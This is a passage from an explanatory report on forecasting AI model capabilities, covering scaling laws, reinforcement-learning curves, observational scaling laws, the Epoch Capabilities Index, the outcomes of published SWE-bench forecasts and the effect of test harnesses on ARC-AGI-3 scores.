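The pass rate is the share of the model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and the mean is taken over a chosen set of problems. Because α and *k* are positive, the right-hand side approaches zero as compute grows, which corresponds to a pass rate of 100 percent. The formula has no floor because a model can in principle solve every problem.

Averaging logarithms gives a lot of weight to hard problems. If a model solves one problem in 90 percent of attempts and another in 10 percent, its average pass rate is 50 percent, but the mean of the logarithms corresponds to only 30 percent. OpenAI's forecast was therefore of a different quantity from the headline score. GPT-4 scored 67 percent on HumanEval, and the company never published a prediction of that score.

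A problem that a small model never solves has a pass rate of zero, which has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one whose results OpenAI showed. It reported that predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

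OpenAI didn't explain that miss. One possible reason is that logarithms magnify small shortfalls near the top of the scale. A model that solves 97 percent of easy problems when the forecast was 99 percent is only two percentage points short, but the quantity in the formula is three times as large as predicted.

Leaving out the hardest problems matters more for detecting capability jumps. An unexpected new ability would most likely appear on problems that the small models could not solve at all, and the formula can't be fitted to those.

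OpenAI gave an example of a trend that would have misled a forecaster. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model judges whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. The task came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and the accuracy of OpenAI's earlier models fell as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecaster who extended it would have predicted a poor score and missed the jump in capability.

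### From loss to a test score

Loss is easier to predict than test scores, so later forecasters often predict it first. They use the training plan to predict how much probability the model will give to the correct answers on a benchmark, then convert that into the share of questions it will get right.

Meta used this method for Llama 3. It trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOP and fitted a line relating compute to their loss on the correct answers of ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating that loss to accuracy, using data from both these models and the older, larger Llama 2 models. The largest Llama 3 model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3,800 times as much as the largest of the small runs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the forecast "only slightly underestimates" the model's final accuracy. As with GPT-4's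 loss, the size of the error appears only on a graph, and Meta showed the result for only one benchmark.

*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), forecasts the task performance of two large models from a "ladder" of 16 small ones. The small models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each size was trained on four different amounts of data. One target model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took less than 1 percent of the compute used for the two targets.

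They predicted the loss on each benchmark's correct answers from *N* and *D*, with the longer formula above. To convert loss into accuracy they used an S-shaped curve:

Accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L0)))

Here *b* is the accuracy at very low loss, *a* is negative, and *a* + *b* is the accuracy of a model that guesses. *L0* is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, and *k* is the curve's steepness. For MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 school and professional subjects, the fitted curve runs from 26 percent to 100 percent.

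The table gives the difference between predicted and actual accuracy in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Error, 7 billion parameters | Error, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |
| Average | 3.8 | 4.2 |

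Four of the forecasts are impressive, but the two at the bottom are bad enough to cause trouble in a review scheme. Both target models did far better on the ARC tests than predicted. With a tolerance of 5 points either way, each result would have counted as unexpectedly high, even though nothing odd had happened in training and the forecasting method was just poor for those tests. ARC Challenge is also the benchmark on which Meta reported its success, so one company's good forecast on a test doesn't guarantee that another company will forecast it well.

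Errors can grow between the two steps. Near the middle of the MMLU curve, an error of 0.01 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by almost one point, and on the steeper HellaSwag curve by more than two. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a different loss that accounts for the wrong answers as well as the right one. On PIQA, accuracy rose from random guessing to 83 percent as that loss fell from 0.69 to 0.65.

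Small models can give a forecaster some warning of a bad forecast. The AI2 team measured how much the results of its largest ladder model varied over the last ten checkpoints. On the four benchmarks where the loss was steadiest, the forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter model came within 2 percent of the actual score. Among the noisier benchmarks, the variation was a poor guide to forecast error. ARC-Challenge was only moderately noisy and had the worst forecast, while the forecast for BoolQ, which the team had left out of its main results as too noisy, came within 2 percent. The measurement therefore helps identify forecasts that deserve trust, but a forecaster can't use it to decide how wide the tolerance range should be for the rest.

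Whether the ladder works also depends on the format of the questions. All these forecasts use a format in which the tester checks which answer text the model assigns the highest probability. In the more familiar format, the model sees lettered options and picks a letter. Models with fewer than several billion parameters score close to chance in this format, so the ladder was useless for it. The team did forecast the two models' MMLU scores to within half a point, but only by using checkpoints from the target runs, up to about half of one run and a quarter of the other. A developer could therefore register such a forecast only partway through training.

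### Predicting the score directly

Apple researchers argue that the detour through loss does more harm than good. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict accuracy *Q* straight from compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

This closely resembles OpenAI's HumanEval formula, except that it takes the logarithm of the average score rather than the average of the logarithms. If ten times the compute raises a model's accuracy from 30 to 40 percent, another tenfold increase should raise it to about 50 percent. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescale the accuracy so that guessing scores zero.

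They fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2 points, ranging from half a point on a science quiz to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

That is better than AI2's average, but the forecasts also extrapolated much less far. AI2's targets used roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run. AI2 also tried a direct forecast, using a more complicated formula, and reported average errors of more than 30 points. The Apple formula has only two constants to fit for each benchmark, which probably makes large errors less likely. It also depends on a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, though the researchers offer a variant that allows the ratio to change. Their largest runs used only about a thousandth of the compute of Llama 3's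 flagship, so the method has not yet been shown to work at the scale where a regulator would want to use it.

A more flexible forecasting method can do better on tests where accuracy follows an unusual curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of public models to predict how accuracy will change. Its average error across 66 tasks was 2.0 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for the usual S-shaped curves. But the network needs the accuracy the model has reached so far, so it is better suited to revising forecasts during training than to making them beforehand.

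### Tests that follow no simple curve

The benchmarks in these studies may be unusually predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested a range of models in 2024. Only 18 of the tasks (39 percent) showed scores improving smoothly as loss fell, along a trend that a simple transformation of the loss would turn into a straight line. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to interpret, or showed no trend.

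The 39 percent measures how well one type of curve fits, not how often forecasts succeed. An S-shaped curve like AI2's might fit some of the tasks that jumped, if the small models' scores had already begun to rise. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better techniques may overcome some of the problems. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a benchmark is predictable just because a few others are.

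The same test can also behave differently in two similar projects, which is more worrying for a developer. The researchers compared 10 tasks that two separate groups had used, and 3 of them showed different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell with scale in one project and improved smoothly in the other. The projects differed in details such as model architecture, question format and the number of answer choices. Forecasters therefore can't rely on another team's curve and have to show that scores on the test follow a curve in their own models.

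The choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. This problem mostly arises when the training data changes. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on an earlier finding that models pre-trained on the same data have about the same abilities at the same loss, even if their architectures differ. But developers often change the data between generations, so they need to train the small models on the new data too, and the previous generation's curve may no longer apply.

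### Reinforcement learning

None of these forecasts cover what happens after pre-training. This hardly mattered for GPT-4, since OpenAI found that the model did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after post-training. Since then, companies have put far more compute into reinforcement learning, which often teaches a model to reason at length before answering. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that OpenAI increased this compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

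A pre-training loss curve can't include that contribution, because two companies could start from the same pre-trained model and get different results from different methods of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues set out to find a curve for this stage as well. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each of them an hour's work by one chip, mostly on training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. Their formula is:

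R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

*R(C)* is the pass rate after *C* GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, *R0* is the pass rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling the pass rate approaches. *Cmid* is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and *B* is the steepness of the curve. With a starting pass rate of 30 percent, a ceiling of 60 percent, a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours and *B* = 1, the model would reach 45 percent after 10,000 GPU-hours, 52.5 percent after 30,000 and 57 percent after 90,000.

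In their longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued the run to 100,000. The pass rate followed the extrapolated curve closely. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5 percent, and the run leveled off at about 65. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100 percent. The estimated ceilings of three models trained with the same recipe differed so little that the researchers adopted a margin of 2 points.

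This is good evidence that a developer can forecast the later part of a stable run, but much weaker evidence about forecasts made before training, since the researchers needed the first half of the run to predict the second. They also measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held back from the training set, and these resembled the training problems more closely than most benchmarks would. In runs that used small batches of problems, the pass rate on these held-back problems kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks stalled.

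The ceiling also depends on details that are easy to overlook. When Khatri and colleagues computed the last layer with greater numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 52 to 61 percent. In the Larch example, a change of that size would be enough to push a model out of its tolerance range. Some methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot, and the researchers' original recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. They leave it to future work to find laws that connect the result to the model's size and pre-training.

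In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), pre-training loss predicted a model's score after a lot of reinforcement learning more closely than it predicted the score beforehand. If this holds generally, pre-training loss remains useful for forecasting even models that owe much of their ability to later training. But the finding comes from a single benchmark of medium difficulty and one controlled set-up. The reinforcement learning method presumably stayed the same across models in that set-up, whereas it changes between real products.

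*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale both fitted the observed part of the training well. The S-shaped curve flattens at a ceiling, while the line rises by the same amount with every doubling of compute. A company planning a much longer run would therefore get two quite different forecasts and have little reason, from its existing data, to choose between them.

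*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tested fitted laws on runs with 10 to 100 times as much compute, a harder test than doubling the compute. It argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and reward rules with which a system practises. A developer that adds a new kind of environment, as the company did with Larch 2, may therefore have no established curve to extend.

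Testing the new stage on small versions of the model would help, but only if they are good enough to learn from it. In the recipe that Khatri and colleagues used, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and learns from the difference between the successes and the failures. If all 16 fail, it learns nothing from that problem. A small model that never repairs a difficult software fault could therefore complete the stage without showing what a larger model would gain.

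### Computation at the time of use

Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 percent of independent attempts. If it can try ten times and a program checks the answers, it has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once, without any change to its training.

Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to cover repeated attempts at programming problems. They found that additional attempts help more when the model has had more training compute, so a developer can't just add the benefit measured on a small model to the forecast for a large one. The extended formula predicted HumanEval results for larger models and more attempts with an average error of 2.8 points.

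Repeated attempts are the simple case because the model stays the same. Reasoning models also use extra computation to think for longer, which they learn to do during reinforcement learning. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length during training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but reached a higher ceiling. This result combines the effects of training and thinking time, and a curve fitted to pre-training runs accounts for neither.

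### How close a forecast can be

A developer can forecast final pre-training loss more closely than any other quantity, provided that it tunes its small models well and trains them on the same data as the large one. For familiar benchmarks run straight after pre-training, an error of about 2 points is realistic on the most predictable tests, but 10 points is possible on others. A developer can also forecast the second half of a stable reinforcement learning run fairly well from the first half. Companies may have better unpublished methods, but the published results don't support smaller error margins than these.

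Forecasters have much less basis for predicting how a finished model will do on long practical tasks after a new stage of reinforcement learning. Larch 2's registered forecast of 46 to 58 percent on a software benchmark was of this kind, and none of the published results would justify such a narrow range. Abilities that the small versions lack altogether are even harder to predict, because there are no scores to fit a curve to.

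Before training, the company could have registered a narrow range for the loss and a wide one for the software score, then narrowed the software range after the early checkpoints of reinforcement learning. *Certified Safe* allows for such revisions, although a revised forecast is a weaker test than the original.

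## Forecasting a model from other developers' models

A regulator or a competitor can base a forecast on the hundreds of models that developers have already released. But two companies can use the same amount of training compute and get models of very different ability, because their data and methods differ. So a single curve relating compute to test score fits badly when it covers every developer's models.

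*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) replaces compute with a measure of general ability calculated from each model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. It calls the resulting formulas *observational scaling laws* because they are fitted to existing models rather than to models trained for the study.

### From a table of scores to a forecast

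The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Ruan and colleagues collected 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trained in much the same way but at different sizes, such as the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The eight benchmarks cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

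The second step condenses the eight columns into a few numbers using principal component analysis, a standard technique. The first principal component, or PC-1, is the weighted sum of the eight scores that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. PC-1 accounts for nearly 80 percent of the variation in the table, and the first three components together account for about 97 percent. A few numbers are enough because a model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others. PC-1 is roughly an overall average, the second component emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflects programming.

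The third step links these capability scores to compute. Within one family, the relationship is close to a straight line:

S = θ × log(C) + ν

*S* is a capability score and *C* is the training compute. Within a model family, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. For PC-1, the line explained more than 90 percent of the variation within each family.

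The last step predicts accuracy on a harder task from the three capability scores, using an S-shaped curve:

Accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−P)), where P = β1 × S1 + β2 × S2 + β3 × S3 + α

The forecaster fits the β values and α separately for each task but uses the same values for every model family. This lets them fit each curve to dozens of models, instead of the three to five usually available from a single family.

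One of the tasks was multiplying two-digit numbers. For the Llama 2 family, the fitted formula reduces to P = 2.22 × log10(C) − 4.45, where C is compute in units of 10^21 FLOP. The smallest Llama 2 model used 84 units, which gives a predicted accuracy of 46 percent, and the largest used 840, which gives 89 percent.

Phi-2, a small model that its developer trained partly on synthetic text, used only 23 units of compute. The formula would predict 19 percent for a Llama 2 model trained with that much compute. It predicts 72 percent for Phi-2 based on its benchmark scores, and a Llama 2 model would need about twelve times Phi-2's compute to get the same prediction. Ruan and colleagues suspect that Phi models look so efficient partly because the count leaves out the compute used to generate their synthetic training text.

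### Predictions for models that did not exist yet

The researchers first tested the method on models they already had. They fitted most of their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the results of the other 30. Four of the tasks came from an earlier list of "emergent" abilities, on which models seem to jump from guessing to competence as they grow. When the researchers plotted many more models, performance rose along a steep but smooth curve. They could often predict where the rise would happen from models that scored only slightly better than chance.

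They also predicted results on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks in which a model takes many actions in a row. They set aside the best tenth of the models, including GPT-4, and predicted their scores accurately from weaker ones. When they set aside the best fifth on AgentBench instead, the predictions were somewhat low.

In May 2024 Ruan and colleagues also registered their fitted formulas as predictions for future models, and promised to report the results four months later. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families. The largest was Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which was trained with more than 400 times as much compute as any model used to fit the formulas.

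The formulas predicted the new models' scores accurately on the emergent tasks. Their predictions were also reasonably accurate on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, when the models reasoned step by step. When the models had to answer directly, the predictions were "a bit off" but better than predictions based on compute.

This is better evidence than most forecasting methods have, but the researchers registered formulas without tolerance ranges. They judged the forecasts by how close the points on a graph lay to a curve, and a stricter judge might have called some of the misses surprises. In a later check on some of the tasks, they calculated 95 percent confidence intervals, and the observed results fell inside them. A review scheme would require such intervals to be published with the formulas.

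### Why the method needs a finished model

The registered formulas predict a model's performance on a harder task from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. To predict how well Llama 3.1 would unscramble words, the researchers first needed its scores on the eight benchmarks. A developer about to start a training run does not yet have these scores for the new model. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws do not apply directly to pre-training.

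Once the model exists, however, the method can reveal an uneven jump on the first day of testing, even if nobody made a forecast before training. Suppose Larch 2's scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge match those of models that find about 20 percent of the security holes in a hacking test, but Larch 2 finds 45 percent.

The method would miss a jump that affected all capabilities equally. If Larch 2 turned out far better than its developer expected at mathematics, programming and hacking alike, its ordinary scores would predict its high hacking score. The model would then lie on the curve, even though the developer had badly misjudged the training recipe.

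An evaluator could run this check without testing many models, since Ruan and colleagues found that 12 carefully chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47. A government institute with a secret hacking test could run it on a dozen public models and have a curve ready for the next release. The main danger is that a model's training data may include questions from the ordinary benchmarks. That would inflate the model's ordinary scores and raise its predicted hacking score, so a real jump in hacking might look normal.

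To use the method before training, a forecaster must first predict the model's capability score. A developer that keeps the same recipe can predict the score from compute, because it knows how the two are related in its own model family. With a new recipe, that relationship no longer applies. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that it would usually give too low a forecast, because it ignores improvements in algorithms. They therefore also tried predicting the score from the release date.

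### Six ways to forecast the leading model

A model's release date is a proxy for compute and algorithms, which affect its capabilities and have both improved fairly steadily. Release dates are also public, whereas most leading developers no longer disclose their training compute. Pimpale and colleagues wanted to predict the capabilities of the best model available at a given time, not the average one, because the best model is the most likely to bring new risks.

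The paper compares six methods, which combine two inputs with three ways of predicting a benchmark score from them. The input is either the model's release date or its training compute, adjusted for models trained on more text than was optimal. One way uses an S-shaped curve to predict the benchmark score directly from the input. The other two first use a straight line to predict a general capability score, then use an S-shaped curve to convert it into a benchmark score.

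The capability score is either PC-1 or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. Elo ratings, like those in chess, have no maximum, so they keep rising after models reach the top of every benchmark. But a rating only has meaning relative to the other models in the pool, and those models change all the time.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four batches, then predicted each batch after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier batches. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the leading models in percentage points, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors.

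| Route | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Even the best method typically missed by about 8 points. The test also covered short periods, some as brief as two months, so it provides little evidence about forecasts made a year or more ahead. Each batch had few leading models, so one unusual release could have changed the ranking of the methods.

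In a separate test on all the models, the researchers used each model's actual capability score instead of predicting it. The typical error was 6.8 points with PC-1 and 8.0 with Elo. So much of the error probably remains even when a forecaster knows a model's general ability, because models of similar ability still differ on particular tests.

### How the SWE-bench forecasts turned out

For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from the Elo rating. They used this method, although it was second-best, because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. In February 2025 they published forecasts for three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real problems from software projects; Cybench, which tests hacking; and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning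 research, with a score of 1 for a human expert.

They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. The low forecast assumed a simple *scaffold*, the program that lets a model use tools. Their scaffold gave the model a command line, a way to run Python and a file editor, and stopped it after 50 messages. The high forecast also used the best results on public leaderboards, where teams had designed scaffolds for the particular test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the SWE-bench problems with the simple scaffold and 62.2 percent with the best public one.

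| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Expected date of a strong score, with 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

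The dates are for high elicitation, except on RE-Bench. The paper's list of contributions rounds the two SWE-bench forecasts to 55 and 85 percent.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the best score on the benchmark had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent over the previous six months. The high forecast was therefore 4 to 6 points too high, which is less than the method's typical error in the earlier test. It was also much closer than a forecast of no progress beyond Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 62.2 percent, which would have been almost 19 points too low.

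The direction of the miss was unexpected, because Pimpale and colleagues had warned that progress might be faster than their curves implied. They had fitted nearly everything to models from before the shift to long reasoning. Apollo Research, whose staff contributed to the project, adds in its summary that some of the authors thought the estimates too conservative.

But the benchmark was faulty. OpenAI audited the 27.6 percent of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of these, or about 16 percent of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and failed every faulty one would score about 84 percent, below the forecast of 85 to 87. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could rise to 100 percent. If they had known about the faulty tests, they would probably have forecast a lower score, perhaps one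 below the actual result.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. This raises scores, while faulty tests lower them, and nobody knows the exact size of either effect. The forecast came close to the published score, but that score is an unreliable measure of how well models repair software. A developer reviewing the same forecast, had it registered one, could blame a miss in either direction on the benchmark.

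The low forecast is harder to judge because it applies only to the researchers' own scaffold. Testing it fairly would require running the leading models of early 2026 with that scaffold. Results from other simple scaffolds are a poor substitute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs the benchmark itself, but according to its page on SWE-bench Verified, it uses only 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. Even Epoch's own scores from before and after that month are not directly comparable.

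The date forecasts would be of little use to a reviewer. The interval for SWE-bench spans almost two years and the one for RE-Bench almost eight, so a model could reach expert level in 2026 or 2032 without counting as a surprise. The wide ranges are justified, since there are few leading models to learn from, but they mean that only an enormous jump would trigger a review.

### Models and tests on one scale

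The capability score PC-1 can be hard to calculate when the models were released years apart. A forecaster needs scores for nearly every model on the same set of benchmarks, but developers replace benchmarks with harder ones once their models get nearly everything right. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have few benchmarks in common.

Schools have a similar problem when they compare pupils who sat different exams. Their solution, *item response theory*, jointly estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies it to AI systems and puts ability and difficulty on the same scale, so that a system with ability 4 has a 50% chance of solving a task with difficulty 4.

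The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50 percent. The slope α determines how quickly the score rises as capability increases. Epoch AI illustrates this with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

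| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A miss of the same size can therefore reflect a larger jump in capability on one test than on another. Suppose a forecaster expects a model to have an ECI of 150, and it scores 10 percentage points higher than expected on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. The WeirdML score corresponds to an ECI about 5 points higher than expected, and the ARC-AGI score to an ECI less than 3 points higher. A developer that declared a tolerance of 10 percentage points on every benchmark would be much stricter on some than on others.

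A computer estimates *C*, *D* and α by searching for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. If the same models do well on one test and badly on another, the second test must be harder. Two models with no test in common can still be compared through other models that share tests with each. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

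The formula depends only on differences, so adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would not change its result. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Every other model's score comes with a range that should contain its true value with 90 percent probability. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scores mean nothing by themselves, but when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that models can complete, as METR measures it.

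### What an outsider can learn from the index

The index uses only benchmark scores, so Epoch AI doesn't need to know a model's size, training compute, data or release date. An outside body that can use a model can therefore place it on the scale even if the developer discloses nothing. For an unreleased model, the outside body would need the developer's permission to run the tests. The current rules require at least four benchmark results between 10 and 90 percent, because results near either end are a poor measure of ability.

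Outsiders can also use the index to forecast a model's benchmark scores. Although the fit ignores dates, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models had risen along a nearly straight line over time, by an estimated 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). An outsider can extend the line to a model's expected release date and use the formula to convert the resulting capability into an expected score on any benchmark whose difficulty and slope are well known. This works badly for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Few models have scored well on them yet, so the fit probably overestimates their difficulty.

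Ho and colleagues checked what such a forecast would have predicted in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. They picked that date because it was about the hardest one to forecast from. The forecast would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. An industry-wide forecast can therefore stay fairly accurate when developers change methods, perhaps because they adopted the new method at different times and each release brought only part of the total improvement.

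Recognising a change in the trend itself is harder. The same researchers built a detector that looks for a bend in the line and tested it on simulated data. Under moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. But it also signalled an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none, and in up to 54 percent under the worst conditions. The researchers recommend using it only to decide what to investigate further. On real data, it estimated a 1.95-fold increase in the rate of progress in April 2024, just short of its twofold threshold.

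A single index value also doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its index value implied, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than expected and Gemini models did better. A reviewer who forecast every coding score from the index alone would keep being surprised by Claude models, even though their strength at coding was predictable from Anthropic's earlier models. The forecast should therefore adjust for each developer's usual strengths.

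A general capability index might barely rise when a model improves sharply in only one field. Epoch AI's domain-specific index partly solves this problem. It keeps the estimated difficulty and slope of each benchmark but recalculates a model's capability from the tests in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. If a model's software index is far above its general index, and the developer's previous models showed no such gap, the model's capabilities have probably jumped unevenly.

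These weaknesses come from the assumptions of item response theory. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) lists two: that one dominant ability explains most of the results, and that once a model's ability is known, its success on one item doesn't affect its chance on another. The second assumption is doubtful for some AI benchmarks. The index has a related problem because it treats each benchmark as a unit. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. Whoever chooses the benchmarks therefore has some influence over the result.

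Developers can also influence the index by publishing only their best scores or by training for particular tests. Epoch AI counters selective publication by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but acknowledges that training for the tests can make the index overestimate a model's capabilities.

Each time Epoch AI adds models or benchmarks, it refits the whole index, and the values of old models can shift slightly. Anyone who registers a forecast in index points should therefore register the exact set of scores and benchmarks as well as the predicted number. Otherwise a model could end up outside its tolerance range because someone added a benchmark. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index so that it doesn't depend on Epoch AI's updates.

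All these forecasts use the industry trend as their baseline, and Larch 2's corrected score looked ordinary by that standard. They would still help the company's reviewers, because an outsider's forecast could serve as the control group that Chan proposed. Outsiders who knew nothing about the training recipe came within a point of the result, while the company that wrote it missed by 15 points. The reviewers would have good reason to ask why the company expected its model to fall so far behind the rest of the industry.

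## Fixing the test conditions before the forecast is made

Because the company had registered a working time for Larch 2, reviewers who found that the testers had doubled it could correct the score from 71 to 67. A forecast of "the model's score" does not specify such conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation is only a claim about a testing configuration. The audit cites METR's finding that, on certain tasks involving tool use, better elicitation changed the results much more than a newer version of the model did.

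### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the scorers divide a human player's number of actions on a level by the model's and square the result, with a maximum of 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 percent for that level, so anything that makes a model take unnecessary actions can lower its score sharply.

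When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, published two scores for it on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap to the harness, or scaffold, around the model. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (*compaction*).

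The two headline scores also come from different settings for *reasoning effort*, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7 percent score used "max" and the 99.9 percent score used "high".

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
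| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

A forecaster who named only the model and the benchmark could have claimed success with almost any number above 17. Registering the harness as well would not have been enough, because reasoning effort changed the score by 45 points on the Standard harness and by about 3 on the other. A developer therefore can't measure the effect of each setting separately and add the effects up.

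A spending limit doesn't determine the result either. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run scored much higher than the Standard run but cost less, at $17,332 compared with $26,098. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but every Astra run in the table cost more. In a registered forecast, somebody would have to record and explain that departure from the plan.

Conditions matter just as much for the older model in a comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. With both models on that harness, the gain is still very large at 55 points, but the mixed comparison inflates it to 92. OpenAI also revised several scores after the launch, raising Sol's result on a hacking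 test from 5.5 to 11.5 percent by using a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

### How to count cheating

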